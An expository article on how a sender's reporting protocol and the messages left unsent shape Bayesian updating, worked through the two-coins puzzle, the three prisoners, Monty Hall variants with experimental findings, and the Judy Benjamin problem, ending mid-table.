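# Interpreting a message as information: how the sender's protocol and the unsent alternatives shape a receiver's update

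## What a message tells a receiver beyond its words

In probability theory and the study of communication, interpreting a message as information means working out how much a receiver should change its beliefs on hearing it. Part of that change depends on the words themselves. If a truthful friend says that a shop is closed, the receiver can rule out that it is open. The rest depends on how the friend came to say so and what the friend would have said if things had been different.

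A message can be informative even when the receiver already knows what it states. Parikh (2017), in *Why We Speak*, repeats an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker and colleagues, in which a man from the mob visits a store owner, admires the store and says it would be a pity if something happened to it. The owner already knew that, but because this particular man chose to say it, the owner learns that he wants money.

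The *state* is the fact the receiver wants to know. The *protocol* is the sender's reporting rule, which gives the probability of each possible message in each state. It need not be written down, and may be just a habit or a result of the question the sender was answering. The *alternatives* are the other messages the sender could have sent, including silence. The receiver has *prior* probabilities for the states before the message and *posterior* probabilities after it.

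### Bayes' rule for messages

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, takes the following form when the evidence is a message m and the state is s:

P(s | m) = P(s) × P(m | s) / P(m)

The posterior probability of a state is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability that the sender sends this message in that state. Dividing by P(m), the sum of these products over all states, only makes the posteriors add up to one.

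P(m | s) is the probability that the sender *sends* m in state s, which can be far lower than the probability that m is *true* in state s. A receiver who overlooks the difference rules out the states that the message contradicts and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In making this *face-value update*, the receiver implicitly assumes that the sender was equally likely to send the message in every state where it is true.

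Dividing the formula for one state by the formula for another removes the denominator:

P(s | m) / P(t | m) = [P(s) / P(t)] × [P(m | s) / P(m | t)]

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the message is in state s than in state t. The message changes the relative odds of s and t only through this ratio. Suppose one sender warns with probability 0.9 when there is danger and 0.3 when there is none, while a less talkative sender warns with probabilities 0.09 and 0.03. Both ratios are 3, so a warning from either sender moves a receiver from even odds of danger to three to one, or a probability of 75%. If the ratio is 1, the message doesn't change the receiver's odds, whatever its words.

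How talkative the sender is matters when no warning comes. If the only alternative to warning is silence, the talkative sender is silent with probability 0.1 in danger and 0.7 in safety, so its silence is seven times as probable in safety as in danger. The quieter sender is silent with probability 0.91 in danger and 0.97 in safety, so its silence is almost no evidence of safety.

### One sentence about two coins

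Someone tosses two fair coins out of the receiver's sight. A truthful sender looks at them and says "one of the coins is heads", meaning at least one. How likely is it now that both are heads?

The receiver cannot answer the question without knowing the protocol. For each of three protocols, the table shows the probability that the sender says the sentence in each state and, below that, the posterior probability of two heads.

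| State | Prior | Sender answers "is there at least one head?" | Sender picks a coin at random and reports it | Sender mentions tails whenever possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Posterior of two heads** | | **1/3** | **1/2** | **1** |

Counting cases gives the same result. In 400 rounds, each state comes up about 100 times. A sender who answers the question says "one of the coins is heads" in 300 rounds, and both coins are heads in 100 of those. A sender who reports a random coin says it in only 200 rounds, because in half of the mixed rounds the report is about tails. The 100 rounds with two heads are half of those 200. A sender who prefers to mention tails says it only in the 100 rounds where both coins are heads.

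All three results come from one expression. Let x be the probability that the sender mentions heads when the coins differ. The posterior probability of two heads is then 1 / (1 + 2x), which falls from 1 to 1/3 as x rises from 0 to 1. The face-value update gives 1/3, which is correct for the sender who was asked the question but too low for the other two. A receiver who goes by face value will offer odds of two to one against two heads, and will lose money at those odds if the sender reports a random coin. Over the 200 rounds in which the sentence comes up, the receiver wins one unit on each of 100 bets and pays out two units on each of the other 100.

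Strong messages are also rare. A sender who mentions tails whenever possible can prove that both coins are heads, but sends the message that proves this in only a quarter of rounds. In the other rounds, the receiver learns that the coins are not both heads. The receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, always average to the prior, which here is 1/4 under every protocol.

Puzzles of this type have long divided readers. Skeptic's *Dice, Mr. Smith, and Monty* covers several, including one by the recreational mathematics writer Martin Gardner, in which a Mr. Smith has two children and at least one is a boy. Gardner first gave the probability of two boys as 1/3 and later conceded that the question was ambiguous. The same ambiguity arises when two dice are rolled and at least one is known to show a six. The chance of a double six is 1/6 if one die rolls under the table and the visible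 one shows a six, but 1/11 if a machine that dings whenever at least one die shows a six has just dinged.

### Protocols in probability theory and in logic

The statistician Glenn Shafer made the general argument in a 1985 article on conditional probability. As Shafer (2021) restates it in *Comment*, updating on a fact B is legitimate only if a protocol had singled out B as one of the things the receiver might learn. Shafer pictures the protocol as a tree in which the learner starts at the root and each observation leads along a branch to a new node. With n yes-or-no observations, there are 2ⁿ paths through the tree and 2 to the power 2ⁿ events defined on them, but the number of nodes grows only in step with 2ⁿ. Since a learner is always at some node, most events are never the whole of what anyone has learned. For example, "at least one head" is an event, but a person who watches the coins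 land one after the other never knows only that.

An earlier article by Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, uses the three prisoners puzzle to show what goes wrong without a protocol. Art, Bob and Carl are in prison. One will be executed and the other two released, and Art gives each a 1/3 probability of being executed. The guard is not allowed to reveal Art's fate but agrees to name another prisoner who will be released, and names Carl. If Art updates on Carl's release, his probability of being executed rises to 1/2. It would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob. Art therefore becomes more pessimistic whatever the guard replies, which cannot be right because posteriors must average to the prior.

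The remedy is to update on the guard's *saying* that Carl will be released. The guard says this with probability 0 if Carl is the one to die and with probability 1 if it is Bob. If it is Art, the guard can name either of the others, and Art might put the probability at 1/2. The posterior for Art is then 1/3, as before, and the posterior for Bob is 2/3. (The Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a door, has the same structure.)

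Many Bayesians would reply that this is nothing new, since one should always update on everything one has learned, including the fact that one learned it. Shafer accepts this principle but concludes that a receiver needs probabilities for each possible message in each state to follow it, and often nobody has them. Art, for example, may have no idea how the guard picks between two names. The principle requires the *full model*, which is the set of all pairs of state and message, with their probabilities. For Monty Hall, as Grünwald and Halpern put it in *Updating Probabilities*, such a model describes where the car is and what the host would have said in all circumstances.

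Shafer allows that an update without an explicit protocol can still be persuasive if whoever supplied the information had no systematic bias in choosing it. The guard fails that test because the guard never names Art. But Shafer found no way to make "no systematic bias" precise except by specifying how the information is chosen, which means writing down a protocol.

Logicians reached a similar view by studying what messages mean. Parikh and Ramanujam (2003), in *A Knowledge Based Semantics of Messages*, identify the meaning of a message with the change it makes in what the parties know. That change depends on the protocol, so the meaning does too. Pacuit's survey *Knowledge in strategic situations* sets out the formal framework. A history is a sequence of events, and a protocol is the set of histories that could arise. Each party sees only some of the events, and knows a fact if it holds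 in every history in the protocol that matches what the party has seen so far. If the protocol allows fewer histories, the same message can leave the receiver knowing more.

Parikh's *States of Knowledge and Group Action* illustrates this with a puzzle. Three children, Jennifer, Sarah and Amy, have been playing in the mud and all have dirty foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one child is dirty, then asks each in turn whether she knows if her own forehead is dirty. Jennifer says "I don't know", and so does Sarah. Amy can now work out that her own forehead is dirty. If it were clean, Sarah would have reasoned that Jennifer, seeing Amy clean, could be in doubt only because Sarah was dirty, and Sarah would have answered that she knew.

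Amy draws a conclusion about herself from Sarah's statement that she doesn't know, but this works only if Sarah is capable of the reasoning. Parikh points out that the inference fails if Sarah is three years old, because she would then say "I don't know" whether Amy was dirty or clean. If Amy is unsure whether Sarah can follow the argument, she can use probabilities. Suppose Amy starts from even odds that she is dirty and thinks it 80% likely that Sarah can follow the argument. Sarah's answer then has probability 1 if Amy is dirty and 0.2 if Amy is clean, so the likelihood ratio is 5 and Amy's posterior probability of being dirty is 5/6.

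Two receivers can learn different amounts from the same sentence if only one of them knows the sender's protocol. In an example from *Hidden Protocols* (van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013), three women sit in a café in the 1950s, and Kate remarks that she is musical and likes the voice of the singer Kathleen Ferrier. "Musical" was then a code word for "gay" that few outsiders knew. Jane, who is gay, understands that Kate is telling her she is gay too, while Ann learns only about Kate's taste in music.

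Parikh and Ramanujam also make the amount of information in a message depend on the protocol, and the coins allow a rough measurement. The receiver begins with two bits of uncertainty, one for each fair toss. "One of the coins is heads" removes about 0.42 of a bit if the sender was answering the question, 0.5 if the sender reported a random coin, and the full two bits if the sender mentions tails whenever possible. A framework built on knowledge alone can distinguish the sender who prefers tails from the other two, because only that sender's protocol rules out one head and one tail. The receiver needs probabilities to distinguish the other two protocols, under which the chance of two heads is 1/3 and 1/2 respectively.

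### When the sender chooses the protocol

So far, we have taken the protocol as given. Often the sender chooses it, anticipating how the receiver will respond, and the receiver's response depends in turn on how they expect the sender to choose. Game theorists model this situation as an *equilibrium*, in which neither the sender can gain by changing only the protocol nor the receiver by changing only their responses, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply to messages that have probability zero under the protocol in every state, because it would require dividing zero by zero. If such a message arrives anyway, the definition does not specify what the receiver should believe.

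Suppose the sender with the two coins must report one of them truthfully and wants the receiver to think two heads as likely as possible. In equilibrium, the sender says "heads" whenever it can, and the receiver, who expects this, assigns a probability of 1/3 to two heads after hearing "heads". Saying "tails" whenever possible is not an equilibrium, because the receiver would then take "heads" as proof of two heads, and a sender with mixed coins would do better to say "heads". A sender that wants the receiver to think two heads as unlikely as possible does say "tails" whenever it can, so hearing "heads" from that sender proves that both coins are heads.

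The interests of speaker and listener do not always determine the protocol. Parikh discusses a man who says he is going to the bank, which might mean a financial institution or the side of a river. Speaker and listener both want the listener to understand what the speaker means. If both use the word for the institution, neither gains by changing alone, and the same is true if both use it for the riverside. Both uses are therefore equilibria, and something other than interests has to select one.

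A receiver of a real message therefore first has to ask what protocol the sender is following. If the receiver knows the protocol, they can calculate the update. If not, they next have to ask what else the sender could have said. In ordinary conversation, a speaker who sees two heads will usually say "both are heads", so when that message is available, "one of the coins is heads" makes two heads very unlikely. The receiver then has to ask what the sender wants, since this affects which of the available messages the sender would choose in each state.

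The receiver must also ask whether the message is complete. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of people in the Netherlands, who often greet each other with three kisses on the cheek, while two are usual elsewhere in Europe. The first two kisses fit both customs, so an observer can't yet tell which one the person is following. A third kiss shows that the person has a tie to the Netherlands, and a clear stop after two suggests the opposite, but an observer who looks away after the second kiss can't draw either conclusion.

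## Computing the update when the protocol is known

A receiver who knows the sender's protocol can calculate the posterior in five steps:

1. List the possible states and their priors.
2. For each state, list the messages the sender could send in it, including silence.
3. Multiply the prior of each state by the probability that the sender sends each message in it. This gives the probability of every pair of state and message, which is the full model.
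4. Keep the pairs that contain the message received and discard the others.
5. Divide the probability of each remaining pair by the total.

A face-value update skips the second and third steps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis find that a TED-Ed video teaches this shortcut, and they correct it by adding the third step's multiplication. Eliminating a hypothesis is then the special case of multiplying by zero.

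### The three prisoners in the full model

In the puzzle of Art, Bob and Carl, the guard can choose which name to give only if Art will die. Let g be the probability that the guard names Carl in that case. The full model has four pairs.

| Who will die | Whom the guard names | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Art | Carl | g/3 |
| Art | Bob | (1 − g)/3 |
| Bob | Carl | 1/3 |
| Carl | Bob | 1/3 |

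Suppose the guard names Carl. Two pairs contain that message, and their probabilities add up to (1 + g)/3. Art's posterior probability of dying is g/3 divided by this total, which is g/(1 + g). This is 1/3 if the guard tosses a fair coin when free to choose, 1/2 if the guard then always names Carl, and 0 if the guard then always names Bob. If the guard names Bob, the same steps give (1 − g)/(2 − g).

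The face-value update gives 1/2 after either name. That is correct for "Carl" only if g is 1 and for "Bob" only if g is 0, so it cannot be correct for both names. If g is 1, for example, hearing "Bob" proves that Art will live, because a guard with a choice would have named Carl.

*Updating Probabilities* extends this result to any truthful sender who has exactly two messages, uses both, and is sometimes but not always in a state where both are true. In a state where only one of the messages is true, the sender has to send that one, and so sends it with probability 1. A face-value update on that message is correct only if the sender also sends it with probability 1 in the states where both are true. That leaves no probability there for the other message, so a face-value update on the other message is wrong. (Statisticians call the condition that fails here coarsening at random.)

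The second step of the procedure includes silence because the guard might refuse to answer. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, found no published version of the puzzle that fully specified the guard's protocol. Suppose the guard always answers when Art is safe, but answers only with probability a when Art is to die, and picks the name at random in that case. Once Art hears "Carl", his probability of dying is a/(a + 2). This is 1/3 if the guard always answers, 1/5 if the guard refuses half the time when Art is to die, and 0 if the guard always refuses when Art is to die. The probability rises above 1/3 if the guard is more likely to answer when Art is to die than when he is safe. Mueser and Granberg point out that a suitable protocol can produce any probability from zero to one.

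### The Monty Hall problem

Steve Selvin posed the Monty Hall problem in a statistics journal in 1975, and it became famous in 1990 through Marilyn vos Savant's column in *Parade* magazine. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, say door 1. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and asks whether the contestant wants to switch to door 2. Vos Savant answered that the contestant should switch, because door 2 wins with probability 2/3. Many readers, including trained mathematicians, insisted that the car was equally likely to be behind either remaining door. According to Mueser and Granberg, the mathematician Paul Erdős reportedly still had trouble accepting the answer after watching a computer simulation.

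The Monty Hall puzzle describes one thing the host did but not what he would have done if the car had been elsewhere. In *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, a *New York Times* article on the dispute, Tierney (1991) reported that Monty Hall himself spotted the flaw in the wording. When Hall hosted the real game show, he sometimes offered contestants a chance to switch and sometimes did not.

Mueser and Granberg give a general solution, building on a 1991 article by the statistician J. P. Morgan and colleagues. Let pᵢ be the prior probability that the car is behind door i, and let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the host opens door j when the car is behind door i. The index j is 0 if the host opens no door. Once the contestant has picked door 1 and seen a goat behind door 3,

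P(staying wins) = p₁p₁₃ / (p₁p₁₃ + p₂p₂₃)

The two products are the probabilities of the two pairs that remain in the full model, in which the host opens door 3 and the car is behind door 1 or door 2. A host might also open door 3 when the car is there, but that case is ruled out because the contestant would have seen the car. Switching wins with the remaining probability. The table applies the formula to four hosts, with the car equally likely to be behind each door at the start.

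| Host | p₁₃ | p₂₃ | Staying wins | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens another door with a goat, choosing at random if both have goats | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Opens one of the other two doors at random, even if the car is there | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always opens another door with a goat, choosing door 3 with probability q if both have goats | q | 1 | q/(1 + q) | 1/(1 + q) |
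| Opens another door only if the first pick was right, choosing at random | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the contestant picks door 1 in 600 games, and the car is behind each door in 200 of them. The standard host, in the first row, opens door 3 in 100 of the games with the car behind door 1 and in all 200 with the car behind door 2. Switching wins in 200 of these 300 games. The random host also opens door 3 in 300 games, but reveals the car in 100 of them. In the other 200, the car is equally often behind doors 1 and 2, so switching wins in half of them. A contestant who sees a goat behind door 3 therefore has reason to switch only if the host is the standard one, even though the goat looks the same in both cases.

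With equal priors, the odds of door 2 against door 1 are the likelihood ratio p₂₃/p₁₃. The standard host must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and opens it with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, so the ratio is 2. Bridge players reason the same way about an opponent's cards. Their principle of restricted choice holds that an opponent is more likely to have played a card because they had no equivalent card to play instead. *A Bridge from Monty Hall to the Hot Hand* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2019) identifies this principle with the likelihood ratio in the odds form of Bayes' rule.

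The host who prefers door 3 is more informative when he opens door 2. If q is 1, he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who sees door 2 open is certain to win by switching. When he opens door 3, switching and staying have equal chances. For any q, switching wins with probability 1/(1 + q) after door 3 and 1/(2 − q) after door 2. Weighted by how often the host opens each door, these average to 2/3. With this host, switching is therefore never worse than staying, and over many games it wins as often as it does with the standard host.

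The host who offers a switch only to contestants who picked correctly is an extreme case. Suppose more generally that a host always opens a door with a goat and offers a switch when the first pick was right, but does so only with probability r when it was wrong. If he chooses at random between two goats, staying wins with probability 1/(1 + 2r), the same expression as the posterior for the two coins. This probability is 1/3 at r = 1, 1/2 at r = 1/2 and 1 at r = 0. Switching is better only if the host makes the offer to more than half of the contestants who picked wrongly.

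Mueser and Granberg also consider a host who chooses the protocol to suit his interests. If he wants the contestant to lose, the contestant stays in every equilibrium. If the contestant were willing to switch, the host would have reason to offer a switch only after a correct first pick, and switching would then always lose. The host can still make some offers after a wrong pick, as long as they are too infrequent to make switching worthwhile. If the host wants the contestant to win, in the most natural equilibrium he opens a door only when the first pick was wrong, so the contestant should always switch. The same offer can therefore favor staying or switching, so a contestant who knows nothing about the host cannot derive a single posterior from it.

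### Right answers from bad arguments

Most published explanations use a shorter argument instead of Bayes' rule. Fallis and Lewis cite more than two dozen books, articles and teaching materials that get the right answer for the standard host, but with reasoning that fails if the host's behaviour or the priors change slightly. They find three such arguments.

One faulty argument relies on the rule that the host may not open the contestant's door. The reasoning is that the host could not have opened door 1, so his opening another door gives the contestant no information about it. Door 1 therefore keeps its probability of 1/3, and door 2 gets the remaining 2/3. But the random host in the table follows the same rule, and when he reveals a goat behind door 3, the probability of door 1 rises to 1/2. It rises because he could have revealed the car only if the first pick was wrong.

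A stronger version of the argument, which relies on what the contestant knew beforehand, also fails. The argument is that the contestant knew the host would open another door and show a goat, so watching him do it cannot change the probability of door 1. The random host is not a counterexample, because nobody knew that he would reveal a goat. Fallis and Lewis's counterexample is a lazy host who always reveals a goat but opens door 2, which has a stiff latch, only if he has to. He is the host in the third row of the table with q equal to 1, and when he opens door 3, the probability of door 1 rises to 1/2. The contestant knew that he would reveal a goat but not which door he would open, and which door he opens can carry information about door 1.

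The third argument is that staying wins one game in three and switching wins exactly when staying loses, so switching wins two games in three. This is also true across all games with the lazy host. But the contestant knows that the host has opened door 3, and so needs the chance that switching wins in games where that happens. With the lazy host, that chance is only 1/2.

Unequal priors can even make staying the better choice. In another example from Fallis and Lewis, the priors for doors 1, 2 and 3 are 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15, and the host follows the standard protocol. In 30 games, the car is behind door 1 in 10, door 2 in 4 and door 3 in 16. If the contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 3 in 9 games. Staying wins 5 of these and switching wins 4. The host opens door 2 in the other 21 games, where staying wins 5 and switching wins 16. Switching wins 20 of the 30 games overall, as the argument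 from counting wins predicts, but the contestant should stay if the host opens door 3.

Fallis and Lewis point out that the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse made this mistake in a 2009 book on the problem. Rosenhouse claimed to prove that revealing a goat never changes the probability of the first door, even with unequal priors. Here it changes from 1/3 to either 5/9 or 5/21, although the average over both cases is still 1/3. Rosenhouse's advice to pick the least likely door first and then switch was nonetheless correct. In this example, picking door 2 and then switching wins 13 games in 15.

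Each of the three arguments depends on an assumption that is false of a host who opens a door only after a correct pick, so such a host does not refute any of them. The argument from counting wins, for instance, requires that a contestant who picked wrongly always gets the chance to switch. Warning readers about such a host is therefore not enough to repair the arguments.

The argument from counting wins is the easiest to repair. It is already correct for a contestant who must decide whether to switch before the host opens a door. If doors 2 and 3 have equal priors and the host has no preference between them, opening one gives the contestant the same information as opening the other, with the labels swapped. Switching is then equally likely to win whichever door the host opens, and since the two chances average to 2/3, both are 2/3. Neither the lazy-host case nor the unequal-priors case meets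 both conditions.

Fallis and Lewis admit that people who give the short arguments may know about the missing steps and leave them out for brevity. But for the two arguments about what the contestant learns, they see no way to fill the gap without Bayes' rule or something equivalent, and a reader who could do that would not need the short argument. The objection also applies to computer simulations, which many authors recommend to anyone who doubts the answer. A simulation that counts wins over all games will give a win rate of about 2/3 for switching even with the lazy host. To answer the question in the puzzle, it should count only games in which the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3.

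These mistakes also matter outside game shows. Suppose someone's keys are equally likely to be in a pocket, a backpack or the car, and the person is too tired to go to the car. Finding nothing in the pockets raises the probability that the keys are in the car to 1/2, even though the person was never going to search there. Someone who assumes that a search reveals nothing about a place they could not have searched will leave the probability at 1/3. Fallis and Lewis recommend asking how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, which gives the right answer for the keys and for every host in the table.

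### How people respond to the protocol

Mueser and Granberg gave 328 undergraduates a questionnaire with four problems, mostly variants of Monty Hall, and no feedback on their answers. Each student saw one of three protocols. The standard host announced in advance that he would open another door to reveal a goat. The random host announced that he would open one of the three doors at random, which leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely to hide the car after a goat appears behind door 3. Students who saw the ambiguous version learned only what the host had done.

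On the first problem, when the questionnaire did not mention the host's aims, 19% of students switched with the standard host, 18% with the random host and 11% in the ambiguous version. Each group had between 53 and 56 students. The differences were not statistically significant, so there was no sign that students could tell the standard host from the random one. About 80% gave the chance of winning as 1/2 whether they stayed or switched, which is the answer a face-value update produces.

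Students paid more attention to what the host wanted. Later problems stated that he hoped the contestant would win or hoped the contestant would lose. In the ambiguous version, 30% switched for the helpful host and 11% for the hostile one. The host's aims should make no difference when he has announced what he will do, and they made little. With the standard host, 28% switched when he was helpful and 32% when he was hostile, and with the random host, 29% and 27% did. Mueser and Granberg infer that about a fifth of students understood, at least implicitly, when the host's aims were relevant. The evidence for this is modest because the comparison uses 53 of the students who saw the ambiguous version, so the gap amounts to about ten people, and because each of the 53 answered for both kinds of host, which drew attention to the contrast.

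In some problems, the host also offered $100 to a contestant who switched. None of the three protocols covered this offer, so the students had to interpret it as a further message. In the ambiguous version, 67% of students accepted the offer when the host was helpful and 33% when the host was hostile. With the standard host, the figures were 78% and 56%. Up to a third of those who explained their answers about the hostile host said they had stayed because they took the offer as a sign that switching would lose.

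Mueser and Granberg argue that students apply habits that work well elsewhere. Refusing a deal from a well-informed opponent is sensible, and when a neutral source rules out one option, the relative odds of the others usually do not change. This would explain why so many students called the odds even and then stayed. Regret may also play a part. *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, a review of the psychological research, describes studies in which people reported stronger regret after losing by switching than after losing by staying. In one experiment, participants watched a virtual player win 90% of the time by switching in a rigged game, but still switched less than half the time themselves.

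People do better on the three prisoners, although the calculation is the same. Mueser and Granberg cite a 1989 study by Shinsuke Shimojo and Shin'ichi Ichikawa in which nearly half of participants said that the prisoner's probability remained 1/3. Many of them seem to have reasoned that the guard was bound to name someone, so the name could not matter. They still answered 1/3 when told that the guard favoured one name, although that answer is then wrong. They had reached the correct answer to the usual puzzle through the faulty argument that Fallis and Lewis refute with the lazy host.

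In a 1998 experiment, the economist Daniel Friedman had people play the Monty Hall game repeatedly and record the results, to study whether practice helps. He regarded the failure to switch as a "pseudo-anomaly", a temporary behaviour in an unfamiliar setting that would disappear as people learned. His players were more likely to switch in a round if switching would have won the round before. They also switched more in later rounds for reasons that his measures of learning did not capture. Later research supports only part of his prediction. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, a systematic review, found that switching became more common with repetition in most studies, but participants in none of the studies came to switch every time.

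Two decades later, in *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly* (2018), James, Friedman and colleagues compared ten variants of the game to isolate the cause of the error. They had 77 students make 30 choices each, paid them for every win and showed them the result of each round. In six of the variants, nobody revealed a losing option. Instead, the experimenter told players that they would win by switching if the prize was at *either* of the two options they had not picked.

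This change had by far the largest effect. Players switched 44.6% of the time in the original game and 91.7% of the time in a variant that differed only in this respect. Across all ten variants, the estimated effect was 44 percentage points. It made no significant difference whether the player or a die made the first pick, which counts against the theory that people stay because they are attached to their own choice. Whether the experimenter knew where the prize was also made no significant difference, but James and colleagues could vary this only in games where nobody revealed a losing option, so the result does not show how players interpret a knowledgeable host who opens a door.

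James and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that people fail to update correctly. Their successful variant removes the need to update, because no message rules anything out and the player only has to compare two options with one. People evidently choose well when they can see that comparison, but go wrong when they have to work it out from what the host reveals. Practice with the easier variant only partly improved play in the original game. Players switched 38.6% of the time when they began with the original game, and 58.5% of the time when they played it after ten rounds of the easier variant. From the last ten rounds, the researchers projected that the typical player of the original game would level off at switching about half the time.

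Interacting with other people may reduce the error more than practice does. Tyran and Slembeck, in *Do institutions promote rationality?*, report that individual learning reduced the error only somewhat in earlier experiments, but that letting participants communicate and compete could eliminate it.

James and colleagues suggest that software for medical diagnosis could combine the probabilities automatically, as their successful variant did for the players. In their example, an illness has three equally likely causes, and doctors can test for only two of them. They request both tests, and negative results always come back before positive ones. When the first negative result arrives, the untestable cause keeps its probability of 1/3 and the other testable cause rises to 2/3, as with the standard host. These probabilities differ only because negative results come first. If the laboratory returned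 accurate results in random order, a first negative would be equally probable under both remaining causes, and each would have a probability of 1/2. The software would therefore need the laboratory's rule for ordering results as well as the results themselves.

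## Messages that state odds: the Judy Benjamin problem

Some messages state only how probable certain possibilities are, without ruling any out as the prison guard and the game-show host do. Van Fraassen (1981) posed the standard example in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, taking its heroine from the film *Private Benjamin*.

Judy Benjamin and her patrol get lost during war games. Half of the terrain belongs to her own side, the Blue Army, and half to the Red Army. Each half has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. She reaches her own headquarters by radio. The duty officer doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but tells her that if she has, the odds are 3:1 that she is in the Red Headquarters area. Then the radio fails. What probability should Judy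 now assign to being in Blue territory?

Most people answer that it is still 1/2. Each Blue area then keeps its probability of 1/4, Red Headquarters rises to 3/8, and Red Second falls to 1/8. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, report that van Fraassen informally surveyed seminar and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly gave this answer.

A face-value update doesn't help Judy, because the message rules out none of the four areas. She can instead treat the message as a constraint on her posterior and look for a rule that picks one posterior from the many that satisfy it. Or she can treat the message as information about what the officer believes, and condition on having received it.

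### The message as a constraint

Suppose Judy simply accepts that she has a 3/4 chance of being in Red Headquarters if she is in Red territory. This settles how she divides the probability of Red between its two areas, but not how probable Red is. Van Fraassen was testing a rule, minimum relative entropy, that is meant to settle the rest. It tells Judy to choose the posterior P′ that satisfies the constraint and makes the following sum over the areas A as small as possible:

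I(P′, P) = Σ P′(A) log [P′(A) / P(A)]

The sum is zero if the posterior equals the prior P, and positive otherwise. The idea is to accept the constraint without drawing any further conclusion. If the constraint is that some event is certain, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. It also matches Jeffrey's rule, which applies when a receiver learns new probabilities for a set of exclusive possibilities and keeps all probabilities conditional on each of them unchanged.

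Let b be the posterior probability of Blue, and let q be the stated probability of Red Headquarters given Red. The posteriors of the two Red areas are then q(1 − b) and (1 − q)(1 − b). With priors of 1/2 for Blue and 1/4 for each Red area, the sum becomes

I = b log 2b + (1 − b) log 2(1 − b) + (1 − b) d(q)

where d(q) = log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The first two terms measure how far Blue has moved from 1/2, and d(q) measures how far the division within Red has moved from even. The rule multiplies d(q) by 1 − b, the *posterior* probability of Red, so Judy can make the total smaller by thinking Red less probable. The minimum is where log [b/(1 − b)] = d(q), which gives

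b / (1 − b) = 2 q^q (1 − q)^(1 − q)

For q = 3/4, the right-hand side is about 1.14 and the probability of Blue is about 0.533. This probability is 0.578 for q = 7/8 and approaches 2/3 as q approaches 1. Since d(q) is positive unless q is 1/2, Blue becomes more probable whenever the officer states odds other than 1:1, even if they favour Red Second.

Van Fraassen joked that Judy seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking, and more so as the danger grew. Grove and Halpern show why this is a real defect. If Judy knows in advance that the officer will state some odds other than 1:1, she knows that Blue will become more probable whatever the officer says, so her posteriors cannot average to her prior. *Updating Probabilities* identifies a class of simpler problems in which the relative entropy rule also fails, agreeing with conditioning in the full model in essentially only trivial cases.

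The constraint reading also doesn't determine which update rule to use. *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019) studies an infinite family of distance measures that all agree with Jeffrey's rule where it applies. Its formulas give Judy the following answers for odds of 3:1.

| Distance from the prior that Judy minimises | Posterior of Blue |
|---|---|
| Inverse relative entropy | 0.500 |
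| Hellinger distance | 0.517 |
| Relative entropy | 0.533 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.556 |

Inverse relative entropy swaps P and P′ in the sum, so it weights the change within Red by the *prior* probability of Red. Judy cannot reduce that weight by changing her probability for Blue, so Blue stays at 1/2.

### The message as information

Grove and Halpern first observe that the officer's statement is false as a description of Judy's own beliefs when she receives it, since she thinks the two Red areas are equally likely. It makes more sense as a true statement about the officer's beliefs, and Judy can condition on it if she has a model of what those beliefs might be.

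In their model, the officer assigns the four areas probabilities that add up to one, and each possible set of four probabilities is one point. The officer states the value q exactly when Red Headquarters has a share q of the total probability of Red. Before the message, Judy considers all the points equally likely.

Under the uniform prior, if the officer gives Blue a total probability of p, every division of the remaining 1 − p between the two Red areas is equally likely, whatever p is. The probability that the officer's q is below x is x, the probability that the officer's probability for Blue is below p is p²(3 − 2p), and the probability of both is the product of the two. Judy therefore learns nothing from q about how probable the officer thinks Blue is.

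The last step is to get from Judy's beliefs about the officer to her beliefs about where she is. Grove and Halpern assume that she trusts the officer, in the sense that her probability for an area is the average of the probabilities the officer might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Before the message, this gives 1/4 for every area, as the story requires. The density of the officer's probability for Blue is 6p(1 − p) before the message and, by independence, also after it. Judy's posterior is therefore

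P(Blue) = ∫ p × 6p(1 − p) dp = 2 − 3/2 = 1/2

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The answer is the same for every q.

Grove and Halpern list five assumptions behind this result:

1. The officer's beliefs are a probability distribution over the four areas.
2. Judy's prior over those distributions is uniform.
3. The officer can send only messages that state the odds within Red, and states them correctly.
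4. The stated q stands for a narrow range of values around q, because any exact value would have probability zero.
5. Judy forms her own probabilities by averaging the officer's.

The result depends on the second, third and fifth, and the second matters mainly because it makes the officer's q independent of the officer's probability for Blue. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, objects that the uniform prior is unrealistic. Under that prior, the officer's probability for Blue is over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as below 0.001, where it would be if the officer had nearly conclusive evidence that Judy is in Red. McCutcheon also discusses the Dirichlet distributions, a more flexible family of priors, some of which make near-certainty common. But q is still independent of the officer's probability for Blue under every Dirichlet distribution that fits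 Judy's own prior, so Blue stays at 1/2.

The answer does change if the officer's evidence connects the two quantities. Suppose Judy described the landscape and the officer compared her description with a map. The table shows three results, each of which leads the officer to state odds of 3:1.

| How well the description fits | Red Headquarters | Red Second | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
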